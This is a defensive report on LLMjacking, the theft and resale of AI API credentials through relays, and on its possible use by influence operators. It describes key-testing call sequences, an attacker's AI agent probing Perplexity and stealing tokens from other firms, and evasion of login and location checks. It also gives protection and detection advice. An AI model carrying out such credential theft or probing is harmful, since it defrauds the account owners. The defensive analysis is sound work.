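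Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has examined the tools the thieves use. Two credential-harvesting platforms first checked with AWS whose key they had, then requested a list of models, then tried several of Anthropic's. Another platform stores Bedrock tokens separately, with their own copy and export functions, which suggests that its builder regards model access as a product. McCloskey (2026) acknowledges in *Beyond valid credentials* that the team saw only the part of that platform that runs in a browser and inferred the rest. The team also found two unrelated scripts that test lists of keys in several AWS regions and save the working keys.

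### From one proxy to a market

Sysdig, a company that sells cloud security software, published the first account of LLMjacking in May 2024. In the attack it described, thieves exploited a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites, to steal cloud credentials, which they used to try to reach Claude 2 and Claude 3. Sysdig's *LLMjacking* projected that such an attack, if undetected, could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day.

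The requests matched the signature of an open-source reverse proxy, software that can relay requests. *LLMjacking* explains that such a proxy keeps the pooled credentials hidden. This makes resale practical because customers can use the model but cannot take the credentials. Sysdig took the proxy as a sign that the thieves wanted money, though it also considered whether they were trying to extract training data.

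By September 2024, Sysdig had found that some thieves used the models themselves, while others sold access to people whose AI provider had banned them or to buyers in sanctioned countries. An influence operator can easily be either kind of buyer, though Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* does not connect these sales to propaganda. Thieves had also begun to switch on models that the victim had not enabled, and Sysdig raised its estimate of the potential cost to more than $100,000 a day for the most advanced models.

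The next large case was Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026 and traced the campaign to one person's online alias. According to Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, the campaign supplied a website that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price and accepted PayPal. In *LLMjacking*, a history of the practice published by Sysdig, Morin (2026) calls it the first such operation that researchers could connect to both a marketplace and a culprit, and argues that buyers no longer need any technical skill.

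The figure of 35,000 is a count of attempts, not victims, and Hackread's daily average of 972 implies about 36 days of recording instead of two full months. Many of the targets were AI servers that their owners had left open without a password. By late January, 60% of the attacks were searches for weaknesses in connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking a model to files and databases. Sysdig counts the use of an open server as LLMjacking, even though it involves no credential theft. Bizarre Bazaar is therefore better evidence of demand for cheap access than of how many keys thieves hold.

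In September 2026 the security firm Team Cymru reported more than 10,000 relay servers that masked malicious AI activity from China. Cimpanu (2026) notes in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* that companies also use such servers for ordinary purposes, such as storing answers for reuse to save money. The server count does not measure how many run on stolen keys.

Relays in China are often called transfer stations, and Unit 42 attributes their growth to the high price of the best models and to providers' regional restrictions. Many advertise on Chinese shopping sites such as Taobao. Software automates most of a relay's work, including swapping real credentials in and out, charging customers and deciding which model receives each request. Unit 42 believes that many relays depend on stolen credentials, since a business that paid full price could not profitably sell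 at a discount. It has responded to cases in which thieves connected an exposed key to a relay within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone stopped them. Unit 42 sells AI security products, including a gateway that manages API keys, and recommends them in its article on these thefts.

### Google's findings on Jet Night

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, draws on cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, handled that year in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Google sells cloud computing, AI models and incident response, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it also sees evidence that outsiders cannot. Unlike Sysdig's early estimates, the report's figures come from real charges. These charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1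 million at some organisations. The sample probably leans towards large losses, because a company with a small unexplained charge is unlikely to hire Mandiant.

Google calls the resale services "LLM mixers". One of them, Jet Night, sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Markovic reports that Google believes Jet Night's price can be profitable only with stolen keys. A thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left one victim with nearly $1 million in charges. Google and Unit 42 do not name the victims in their million-dollar cases, so they may be describing the same incident.

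The average Jet Night call cost a little under $2, which gives a rough idea of what its customers were doing. At $15 per million tokens, $2 pays for about 133,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, whereas a 150-token social media post costs about a fifth of a cent. Even if the customers used models several times as expensive, most of the money must have gone on jobs much longer than writing posts, such as running programming agents that read large amounts of code. Some customers could still have been writing propaganda, since thousands of short posts would hardly change the total.

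One attacker registered a web address that resembled one of the victim's internal computers and used it to route the company's AI access to a reseller's customers. UNC6993 generated extra keys in its victims' cloud projects and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another thief got around usage limits by repeatedly creating and deleting accounts, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft had cost.

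Google expects criminals to increasingly choose LLMjacking over cryptojacking, the use of a victim's computers to mine cryptocurrency. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, was worried that cheap stolen access could lead to a "deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". He was talking about hacking, and Sugue quotes nothing from him about propaganda.

### The attack on Perplexity

Some thieves put a lot of effort into reaching a hosted model. In December 2026, the AI search company Perplexity disclosed that it had been attacked. Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*, reports that the attacker wanted to use models on Amazon Bedrock and set an AI agent to look for Perplexity's cloud credentials.

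The attacker opened a few disposable accounts in late October and at first sent little traffic. On 2 November the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, or about 60 a second. It tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch credentials for it and guessed at the names of more than 3,300 files that might contain secrets. It used more than 40 email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses to avoid being blocked. Every attempt failed, according to Perplexity, and the probing stopped within a week of the first large burst.

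During the attack, Perplexity's security team found the attacker's server, where more than 10,000 files were open to anyone. The files showed that the agent ran on an open-source framework for automated security testing, which records each discovery and assigns new tasks. In one campaign, a single agent created 276 further tasks for itself in 19.5 hours. The agent marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, but later tasks used 19 of them as starting points.

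The files also showed that the agent had stolen tokens and other secrets from two other companies. At one, someone had deleted a customer's access token from the company's code, but the token remained in the code's saved history and still worked. The agent found it and used it to take control of that customer's workspace.

Perplexity itself judged that its defences held, and it credits an agent product that it sells with spotting the attack. The evidence about the attacker is stronger because it comes from the attacker's own files. It shows how the attacker worked and what they were after, but it is still unclear why they wanted Bedrock.

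### Buying through a relay

Relays appeal to influence operators mainly because the operators do not have to deal with the AI provider. Unit 42 notes that customers can buy a seller's credits anonymously. The operator does not have to register with OpenAI or Anthropic, supply a phone number or find a payment card from a permitted country. The provider receives requests from the relay's server under a victim's credentials, so a regional block on the operator's country has no effect. A relay can therefore replace both the VPNs and the ChatGPT accounts that the exposed Russian and Iranian operators used.

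A relay also mixes the operator's requests with those of other customers. Unit 42 says relays can generate tens of millions of calls a day. If a relay handles 20 million, an operator who uses it to write 10,000 posts a day, each with one call, would account for one call in every 2,000. Because the software rotates credentials, these calls may be spread over several victims' accounts, and an investigator who examines one would find only part of the campaign. If the provider bans that account, the relay can move the operator to another.

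Many of the other customers are developers who want cheap access, which makes an operator somewhat harder to spot. A Chinese operator on a relay might not stand out, since developers in China use the same services to get around the same restrictions. But the provider can still read the requests, which may reveal the operator.

An operator who writes 10,000 posts a day would save only about $20 a day with an unlimited $60 plan, assuming "unlimited" covers that volume.

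Access can also disappear at any moment. Jet Night has announced several outages to its subscribers, and Google thinks victims probably caused them by discovering the theft and revoking their keys. An operator who prepares articles a week ahead can wait for the service to return, but one whose fake personas hold live conversations might see them all fall silent at once.

The seller is a greater risk for anyone with secrets. Unit 42 warns that relay owners may monitor their customers' sessions and mine them for sensitive data. If Dark Clark's operators had sent their internal reports through a relay, both the AI provider and a criminal could have read them, and the criminal might have sold them or used them for blackmail. A lawsuit against the seller, like the one against the reseller Storm-2139, could also expose the reports. Politology, already worried about leaks through AI tools, would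 have good reason to avoid such a service.

Finally, customers cannot be sure which model they are using. According to Unit 42, relays may send prompts to a worse model than the one the customer paid for. TechRadar describes a thief who offered several companies' models under a single invented brand. The difference may not matter for a simple comment, but if a substitution lowered the share of usable drafts by ten percentage points, the extra review could cost several times what the relay had saved.

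## Protecting API keys and user accounts

Relays run on poorly protected credentials, and an organisation that pays for AI access can take six steps to protect its own. The first five make a credential harder to steal or less useful to a thief, and the sixth, a hard spending limit, reduces the loss if the others fail. This advice comes mostly from companies that deal with credentials stolen for resale. No public case shows how well it works against an influence operator, who may want far less from a stolen key than a reseller does.

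### List every credential that can call a model

An organisation needs a list of its AI credentials so that none are forgotten and left unprotected. The list should cover API keys, staff logins for chatbots, cloud identities with permission to switch on AI services, and any keys that suppliers hold. Each entry should name an owner and the program that uses the credential. If nobody claims a key, an administrator can disable it and see whether anyone reports a problem.

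The list also has to record what each key can do now, which may differ from its original purpose. The Google Cloud keys that now give access to Gemini were originally only project identifiers. Tom's Hardware reports that one customer with a $7 budget was billed $18,000 after an attacker sent 60,000 requests with a forgotten public key.

Sugue reports that Google also recommends scanning cloud accounts for unapproved AI tools. All this takes staff time, and the list of keys is out of date as soon as a developer creates another. The list is easier to maintain if only a few people can create keys.

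### Replace long-lived keys with short-lived ones

An ordinary API key usually works until somebody revokes it, but a short-lived credential expires, often within an hour. Each short-lived credential belongs to one workload, meaning a particular program running in a known place. When the program needs a model, the platform it runs on issues a signed statement of the program's identity. The program sends this to the cloud provider, which checks the signature, looks up what the workload may do and returns a temporary credential. Developers then have no permanent key to paste into their code, and a reseller who gets hold of a temporary credential cannot keep it in a pool for long.

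Engineers must first set up trust between the two systems, and long-running programs must renew their credentials. Some tools accept only a permanent key. The organisation can replace such a key on a schedule and keep it in a secrets manager, a locked store that programs query when they run.

Credential expiry does not help much if the thief controls the workload, because the thief can request another credential. Techzine describes malware called DUSTMAKER that steals identity tokens from GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code, and uses them to publish software packages with valid certificates of origin. Those thefts gave access to a software library, but a workload may use the same kind of token to reach an AI model. The Hacker News reports that attackers in Google's investigations abused the right to issue tokens to create temporary credentials for more powerful accounts,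 then took passwords and API keys from secrets managers. An organisation that adopts short-lived credentials should therefore restrict who can issue them.

An hour of access with a stolen credential may also be enough for an influence operator. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 100,000 output tokens a minute as the lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2, which is enough to write 10,000 posts of 150 tokens each in 15 minutes. The operator would have to steal another credential to write the next day's posts.

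### Limit models, regions and networks

A credential should allow only what its program needs. If a support chatbot uses one small model in one cloud region, a policy can allow that model in that region and block everything else. The same policy can block the credential from creating keys or turning on new AI services. In accounts where nobody uses AI, administrators can block those services entirely. This would have made theft harder in the cases where Google's clients had never activated them.

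These limits also make a stolen key harder to sell. Thieves run scripts to check whether a key works with expensive models in several regions, and a key that works only with a small model has little resale value. Such a key is still useful to an influence operator, since a small model can write adequate comments.

Network limits are more useful against such an operator. The cloud provider refuses any request that doesn't come from one of the organisation's addresses, so a copied key does not work from a relay or the operator's own computer. These limits are considerably inconvenient for staff who travel and for programs whose addresses change. They also fail when the thief works from inside the victim's network. SiliconANGLE reports that in the campaign that took thousands of credentials in under six hours, the attacker's traffic came from the victim's own addresses.

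Tight permissions also block legitimate work. A developer who wants to try a new model has to request access, and a hurried administrator may grant access to every model to avoid further requests. Separate credentials for experiments, with a low spending limit, make this less likely.

### Scan code and logs for leaked secrets

Many API keys have a recognisable format, so software can search for them in code, build logs and shared documents. Scanners are most useful on the developer's computer or when code is submitted to the repository, because they can block a change before anyone else sees it. They must also search the code's saved history. The agent that attacked Perplexity found a working token in the code history of another company.

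A nightly scan would be too slow to protect a key in public code. GBHackers (2025) describes an experiment in which Entro Labs, a security company, published working AWS keys on sites including GitHub and Pastebin. Attackers began to investigate them after 17 minutes on average, and in one case after nine. The owner of an exposed key should therefore assume that somebody has copied it, and revoke it before cleaning up the code.

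Scanners produce false alarms, and developers who see too many learn to dismiss them. Scanners also miss keys in unfamiliar formats and cannot help when malware takes a key from a laptop.

### Require phishing-resistant login for people

Attackers can steal both a password and a one-time code if the user types them into a fake login page. A passkey or hardware security key prevents this by tying the login to the real site's address. The service sends a random challenge, the user's device signs it together with the site's address, and the service checks the signature. A signature made for a fake address does not work on the real site. Google recommends this kind of login for cloud consoles, identity systems and developer platforms, according to Sugue.

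Staff need compatible devices and a way to regain access to their accounts when they lose one. That recovery process can become the weak point if a help desk resets an account for anyone who tells a convincing story.

Strong authentication protects an account only at login. It would not have stopped UNC6993 from collecting session tokens through its fake community page. The Hacker News reports that other attackers used the cloud credentials of company staff to generate new access keys, bypassing the second login factor. Shorter sessions limit the use of stolen tokens, though people have to log in more often. Companies can make it harder for attackers to generate keys by denying most staff permission to create them.

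### Set caps as well as alerts

A spending alert sends a message when charges reach a chosen amount but lets use of the model continue, while a spending cap makes further requests fail. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes both. A customer who enters a monthly limit must also turn on the setting that enforces it. According to Torii, a software company, OpenAI removed spending caps earlier in 2026 and brought them back on 22 July, so customers who set one before then should check that it still works.

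Other large providers also offer caps, with terms given in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, Mistral's *Manage Workspace usage and limits*, Anthropic's page on rate limits and AWS's *Create a spend limit in Amazon Settings*.

| Provider | What a monthly cap can cover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An organisation or one project | Charges can slightly exceed the cap |
| Google Cloud | One service in one project | No single cap for several projects; the customer pays any excess |
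| Anthropic | An organisation or one workspace | A cap on the default workspace may miss some use, including agent sessions |
| AWS | One project | Available only to a limited number of customers so far |
| Mistral | One workspace | Each workspace needs its own cap |

The gap at AWS matters because thieves often target its Bedrock service. A guide on AWS re:Post, Amazon's site for customer questions and advice, warns that alerts alone do not stop spending. Customers without the new project limits have to build their own cut-off. The re:Post guide *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a system that withdraws a user's permission to call models. One version costs about $3.50 a month and uses data about an hour old. A faster version, which reads usage logs, costs about $15.50 a month.

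When a thief's usage triggers a spending cap, the owner's requests fail too. The new AWS limit stops every resource in the project, and AWS permanently deletes the project's data if the owner takes no action for 90 days. Google Cloud pauses only the chosen service, but once somebody lifts the cap, it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. A thief with billing permissions could also lift the cap, so the identities that call models should not have those permissions.

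### A $5,000 cap in the Google incident

Jet Night's supplier ran up nearly $1 million in charges in under eight hours, or about $125,000 an hour. If the rate was steady, an instant cap of $5,000 would have stopped the theft in under three minutes:

$5,000 / $125,000 per hour = 0.04 hours = 2.4 minutes.

In practice, spending caps don't stop charges immediately. Caps in Google AI Studio have a delay of about ten minutes, during which the customer still pays for usage (Stephen and Babar, 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*). At $125,000 an hour, that delay would add almost $21,000 to the bill.

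| Control set at $5,000 | When use stops | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instant cap | 2.4 minutes | $5,000 |
| Cap with a ten-minute delay | 12.4 minutes | $26,000 |
| Cut-off using data an hour old | 62.4 minutes | $130,000 |
| Next-day billing alert | After the theft has ended | Nearly $1 million |

The slower cap would still have prevented about 97% of the loss. AWS Budgets, the company's standard alert tool, could easily have missed the whole event because AWS typically updates the tool's data every 8 to 12 hours.

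An organisation should not rely on the provider's default limit. Anthropic's Scale tier has a monthly cap of $200,000, which would allow more than an hour and a half of theft at this rate, and its Custom tier has no monthly cap. Google raises its account-wide cap automatically as a customer's usage and payment history grow. According to Tom's Hardware, the Google Cloud customer with the $18,000 bill had a $1,400 spending cap, so it is worth testing a cap before relying on it.

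Rate limits also help because they give other controls more time to work. Anthropic's highest standard limits for Fable 5.2 allow 4 million uncached input tokens and 800,000 output tokens a minute. At the flat $15 per million tokens assumed earlier, that comes to $72 a minute, or about $4,300 an hour. A thief could spend more by using several models at once, because many have separate limits. Anthropic also restricts sudden growth in usage but exempts batch jobs. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands support for Service Quotas* describes token limits for each model, which restrict speed without capping the monthly total.

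### Why a text-only operator may stay under the cap

An influence operator who spends $22.50 a day on posts would add about $675 to a monthly bill. If the victim normally spends $2,000 a month and has a $5,000 monthly cap, the combined charges would stay below the cap. With a cap only $500 above normal use, they would reach it after about 28 days, and the victim's own programs would stop too. The $3,000-a-day agent operation imagined earlier would reach a $5,000 cap on its second day.

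Spending limits over shorter periods restrict how much a hijacker can use at once. Anthropic lets organisations set daily or weekly limits for individual users as well as monthly ones. A $10 daily limit on the account that the text operator hijacked would cut the operator's output by more than half, but it would also interrupt an employee who had an unusually busy day.

Short-lived credentials and network limits protect an organisation better against this kind of theft, because they work regardless of how much the thief spends. If they fail, the organisation or the provider has to notice unfamiliar use of the account.

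### When a supplier loses the secrets

A customer can follow all of this advice and still lose secrets through another company. Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that in the first, somebody used internal Fireworks credentials to reach customer accounts. The breach affected secrets, datasets and incomplete models in a limited number of accounts. The customers' own login rules could not have stopped an intruder who was using the supplier's credentials.

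The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they went through that company to reach the machines. They obtained internal data, invoices and AI datasets, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks linked its breaches to the wider wave of LLMjacking and attributed the first to a financially motivated group. Neither account connects the stolen secrets to an influence operation.

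Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and classify how customers used AI. Notion said it learned of the incident on 2 November, nine days after the intruders reached the research machines. It disconnected its systems, deleted its data from Fireworks and switched off the feature that depended on the classification. On 6 November, Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data. Deleting the data limited further exposure but could not remove anything the intruders had already copied.

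Tools that manage AI keys carry the same risk. *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers entered an AWS account belonging to Braintrust in May 2026. Braintrust monitors AI applications and stores customers' keys for AI services. An earlier attack compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to route requests to many models. Mercor, an AI startup, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. A gateway makes spending limits and permissions easier to manage, but a thief who breaks into it can get many keys at once.

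Customers can give each supplier its own key, with a low cap and access only to the models that supplier needs, so that they can cut off one supplier without stopping everything else. On Claude, separate workspaces make this quicker because archiving a workspace disables all its keys, though Anthropic warns that archiving cannot be undone. A contract can also require suppliers to report a breach within a set number of days.

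After its breach, Braintrust advised customers to revoke or delete their old keys, enter new ones and check the timestamps to confirm the change, according to SecurityWeek. Customers must revoke an exposed key at the AI provider that issued it, because deleting it from the supplier's settings does not disable a thief's copy. They should also check usage from the earliest possible date of the breach, since the supplier's warning may come days later.

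## Detecting a hijacked account and covert political use

To catch an influence operator on a stolen account, a provider has to notice both that someone other than the owner is using it and that the output serves an influence operation. Either can be true without the other. Security companies have learned to recognise hijacking from accounts stolen for resale. AI companies have learned to recognise influence operations from accounts that, as far as anyone knows, the operators opened themselves. Nobody has published a case in which a provider had to recognise both on the same account.

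### What key testing looks like in a log

Thieves usually test a key before they use or sell it, and the tests leave recognisable entries in the account's logs. McCloskey described the AWS calls made by one of the two key-testing scripts that Datadog found. A defender can search the logs for those calls.

| Step | AWS's name for the call | What the thief learns |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity | GetCallerIdentity | Whether the key works, and whose account it belongs to |
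| List models, region by region | ListFoundationModels | Which models the account might offer |
| List routing profiles | ListInferenceProfiles | Other ways to reach those models |
| Send a tiny request | Converse | Whether the key can run a model at the owner's expense |
| Look up credits | GetCredits | How much promotional credit the account has left |

The tiny request consists of the word "ping", and the script limits the answer to four tokens, so a test costs almost nothing. Other tools use the InvokeModel call for the same purpose, and McCloskey recommends monitoring both. A thief can easily replace "ping" with another word but still has to find out which models a key gives access to, so the order of the calls is probably a better clue.

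Defenders can also watch for an error that AWS returns to Claude requests. AWS requires new customers to describe their intended use, once per account or organisation, before they call any Claude model. If nobody has done so, every Claude request fails with this error, and the script stops trying Claude models in that region. The error is a strong warning in a company that doesn't use AI, but it won't appear in an account whose owner already uses Claude.

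Antipov (2026), in *Одно слово «ping» открывает хакерам чужие нейросети*, reports that Datadog saw similar testing at 12 organisations in 30 days. The thieves most often tried models in several regions. Datadog can count only the cases it detects among its own customers, so the figure does not show how common such testing is across cloud accounts in general.

Elastic, a security software company, publishes a detection rule for this behaviour called *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*. It raises an alert when a long-lived key lists the available models and successfully calls one within 15 minutes. The rule could also flag a developer setting up a new program, and it would miss a thief who calls a model by name without listing the models first.

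Customers also need to know what their logs leave out. According to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, the standard event history covers the last 90 days in one region, so an administrator who checks only the company's usual region will miss tests run in other regions. Customers who want a longer record have to set one up. Sysdig found that some failed calls left no sign of the error in the log. The event history also omits the text of prompts, so it can help reveal a theft but not what the thief wrote.

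### From one test call to 800,000

At least nine platforms for AI developers disclosed security incidents in October 2026. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, followed two corporate keys that thieves had stolen in one of these breaches. The researchers work for Wiz, which sells cloud security, and they had logs of what happened next. For one of the keys, they give this sequence:

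| Time | Activity on the key |
|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | One call from a home internet address. It asked for Claude Fable 5.1, failed, and succeeded with Opus 5.5. |
| The next four days | A trickle of calls from one small program, apparently to check that the key still worked |
| Day four | One call to each of many developers' models, from dozens of addresses |
| A few hours later | A script looked up the account's usage limits, and heavy use began 22 seconds afterwards |
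| The next 30 hours | About 800,000 calls, of which about 90% succeeded |

The victim had four days to notice the theft before it became expensive. Until then, most of the key's traffic had come from the supplier's servers, so even one call from a home internet connection was unusual. A volume alert would probably have missed the thief's early calls, which ranged from 14 to 120 a day across the two keys.

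The calls on the two keys also ran about a minute apart, day after day, which led the researchers to conclude that one program was checking both. Neither victim could have seen this alone, but a cloud provider or a security company with several affected customers can compare accounts this way.

### Signs that someone else is using the account

Each of the usual signals of account takeover also has innocent causes.

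| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent causes |
|---|---|---|
| New location or network | A thief or relay is calling from its own servers | Travel, a VPN, a change of cloud provider |
| New device or program | Someone has copied a token or key | A new laptop, a software update |
| Unfamiliar models or regions | Testing, or a reseller's customers choosing models | A developer comparing models |
| Bursts of tiny requests | Testing | An automatic check that a service is running |
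| Sharp rise in volume | Resale | A product launch, a large batch job |
| New language, subject or working hours | A different person is writing | A new employee, a foreign client |

These signals are more informative when a detector compares an account with its own past activity. Another rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*, flags rapid calls to one model. Elastic warns that legitimate programs may exceed any fixed threshold and advises checking who made the calls, from which address and with what software before treating them as malicious.

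Thieves can hide some of these changes, especially when they steal a session token. Okta, a company that sells login software, examined a free sample of data that malware had stolen from 5,871 infected computers. The sample contained 561 login tokens for Anthropic's services, 164 of which had not expired when a seller released the data in August 2026. It also contained 2,937 encrypted tokens, mostly set by OpenAI. The study shows that stolen chatbot sessions circulate, but not how many still worked or whether any influence operator wanted them.

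A thief can load such a token into a browser designed to avoid security checks and use a proxy to defeat "impossible travel" checks, which look for logins from places too far apart for one person to have made both. Okta sells a product that reassesses a session when its network address or device changes, so it has an interest in stressing this risk. Okta also reports that some AI providers detect abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards from the account.

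### Signs of an influence operation

A provider that looks for political opinions will mostly find ordinary citizens. Deception is a better sign of covert political use, for example when one account writes in the voices of many invented people or asks the model to hide who is behind a message. In June 2026, OpenAI found accounts that invented US residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Their operators also used ChatGPT to extract usernames, add links to X and YouTube, format data for worksheets and polish work reports.

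In October 2025, OpenAI described a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating text or creating a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. An investigator therefore has to consider an account's requests together. A list of usernames, a set of invented biographies and a report to a superior are much more suspicious together in one account than spread across three.

Links between accounts can reveal more of an operation, but they are easy to overrate. OpenAI found that an X account in an operation it called "Tech and Tariffs" had posted the same images of the Philippine president as fake accounts from an earlier Chinese operation. OpenAI considered this too little evidence to connect the two operations. The same people may have run both, but one operation could also have copied the other's images.

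A match between an AI account's output and a public post is stronger evidence. OpenAI's June report shows an original picture of a data centre beside an AI-edited version that a probably fake account posted on X. If the edited image is in the provider's records, investigators can tell which AI account produced it, but not who was using that account. Text is harder to match because an operator can edit or translate it before posting, and many people write similar short comments.

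Investigators can also use public material when account details are false. Antoniuk reports that the articles by the seven invented Iranian journalists appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. If a provider still has the outputs, an investigator could search them for drafts, starting with those names, even if the operators had used several victims' accounts.

### A reseller and a single operator

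The thief in the Wiz case made about 27,000 calls an hour. An influence operator who writes 10,000 posts a day, one per call, would make about 420 calls an hour, or about 60 if each call produced seven posts, as the Rybar-linked user's prompt did. The Iranian operation published fewer than two articles a week on average, which one employee with a chatbot could easily produce.

A reseller's traffic is also mixed, because customers ask for different models, write in different languages and work at different hours. Much of the traffic may be code. A single operator's traffic is more uniform and may look like that of a marketing department, which also writes slogans, adapts posts for several audiences and translates them. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation whose activity was consistent with that of a marketing company.

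The victim's business therefore affects how easy the operator is to spot. Sugue reports that victims in Google's cases included transport, retail and financial companies. Batches of comments about a foreign election would look odd in a transport company's account, though someone would have to read them to notice, and they might pass for a client's campaign in a marketing agency's account. Better clues at the agency would be a new network address, unusual hours, or prompts in a language that nobody there speaks.

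If the operator buys access through a relay, the relay's heavy traffic makes the theft easier to detect. A provider might then quickly cut off the stolen key without learning that it had interrupted an influence operation.

### When the account details belong to a victim

A hijacked account's registration details identify the victim. Banning the account stops the victim's work but may not stop the operator's. If the provider publishes its findings without recognising the theft, it could accuse an innocent company of spreading propaganda.

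Investigators can look for a break in the account's history. If the network, software and language all changed on the day the deceptive requests began, a hijacking is likely. If the same person seems to have made both ordinary and deceptive requests for months, the owner is a more plausible suspect. An operator caught using its own account has a reason to claim it was hijacked, and the provider can test that claim only if it has records from before the supposed theft.

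The provider can also ask the owner about the suspicious requests, preferably using contact details that were on file before the change, since a thief may have replaced them.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when hijacking is rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and thieves control 1,000 of them. Its detector catches 95% of hijacked accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. All the numbers in this example are invented.

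| Stage | Hijacked accounts flagged | Other accounts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 950 | 49,995 | 1.9% |
| Second, independent test | 855 | 500 | 63% |

The first test flags about 51,000 accounts, and more than 98% of them are not hijacked. If a person spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 8,500 hours, or more than four people's work for a year. The provider therefore applies a second test to the flagged accounts, which catches 90% of the hijacked ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. This cuts the review to about 226 hours, but the two tests together miss 145 hijacked accounts.

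The same result follows from multiplying the odds. Before any test, the odds that an account is hijacked are 1 to 9,999. Each positive test multiplies them by its catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate:

(1/9,999) × (0.95/0.005) × (0.90/0.01) ≈ 1.71.

Odds of 1.71 to 1 correspond to a probability of 63%.

The multiplication is valid only if the tests' errors are independent, and with real signals they rarely are. A customer who flies to Tokyo with a new laptop changes location, device and working hours at once. If the second test wrongly flagged 30% of the innocent accounts that had already failed the first, about 15,000 innocent accounts would fail both tests, and only 5% of the accounts that failed both would be hijacked. Related tests can also miss a thief together, because one well-chosen proxy can defeat several location checks.

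A provider learns more by combining evidence with different causes. For example, it may find that someone tested several companies' API keys at the same time, and that the owner of one key does not recognise the requests made with it.

Finding influence operators is even harder. If 10 of the 1,000 hijacked accounts served influence operations, about nine would be among the 1,355 accounts that failed both independent tests. Reviewers would have to examine nearly 160 accounts, on average, to find each influence account.

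An outside lead makes it more likely that a flagged account really is hijacked. Suppose a social media company's tip narrows the search to 200 accounts, one of which is hijacked. The first test alone would probably catch it and would wrongly flag about one other. Providers therefore have good reason to start from known fake accounts or articles when they can, instead of scanning every customer for propaganda.

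### Identity checks and their limits

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users to verify their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need a physical government photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic may request verification when a user tries to use certain capabilities or during routine checks for abuse.

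Persona Identities, an outside company, holds the ID images and selfies. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, and will disclose data in response to valid legal demands. It promises not to train its models on the data. Anthropic decides how long to keep the records but does not specify the length of time on its help page. Customers who think Anthropic has wrongly banned them can appeal.

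Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona collects facial geometry, a form of biometric data. It suggests that Claude may become the first major AI chatbot with mandatory government ID checks. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*, Anthropic has not said what share of users will face the checks.

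An identity check at registration does not stop a hijacker, because the owner has already passed it. Repeating the check when an account's behaviour suddenly changes would be more useful, since a thief with only a session token would struggle to present the owner's passport and match the owner's face. This would not work for API keys, which programs use without anyone at a camera, so the provider would have to contact the organisation's administrator instead.

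There are serious objections to collecting users' identity data. If the data leaks, users can't replace their faces as easily as their passwords. The US Government Accountability Office has warned about the concentration of sensitive identity data at outside vendors, according to ID Tech Wire. In April 2026, Wisconsin's governor vetoed a state age-verification bill over the privacy risks of collecting IDs and biometric data.

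Measures to detect misuse can harm dissidents and journalists more than most customers. A dissident, like an influence operator, may use a VPN and a pseudonym, write about politics at odd hours, and work in a language that does not match the account's apparent location. A journalist who investigates propaganda may paste hundreds of fake posts into a chatbot and ask for translations. If a provider bans such accounts automatically, it will silence some of the people influence operations target. If it demands identification, it creates a record that a hostile government could try to obtain.

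### How much providers and customers should keep

Longer records help investigators compare an account before and after a suspected theft. The earliest known article in the Iranian operation appeared about 15 months before OpenAI exposed it. A company with only AWS's standard 90-day history could not check whether thieves had been using its account that far back. But stored prompts may contain business secrets, medical questions or a journalist's sources, and the supplier breaches of October 2026 showed that criminals can reach stored data.

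As a compromise, a provider could keep the time, network address and model used for each request longer than the text. That would preserve much of the evidence of an account takeover, but little evidence of propaganda. The provider could also replace old outputs with fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the text. An investigator could then check whether a suspicious post matches an output without being able to browse customers' conversations. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if the operator changes a single word, while a looser one still matches after small edits but produces more false matches.

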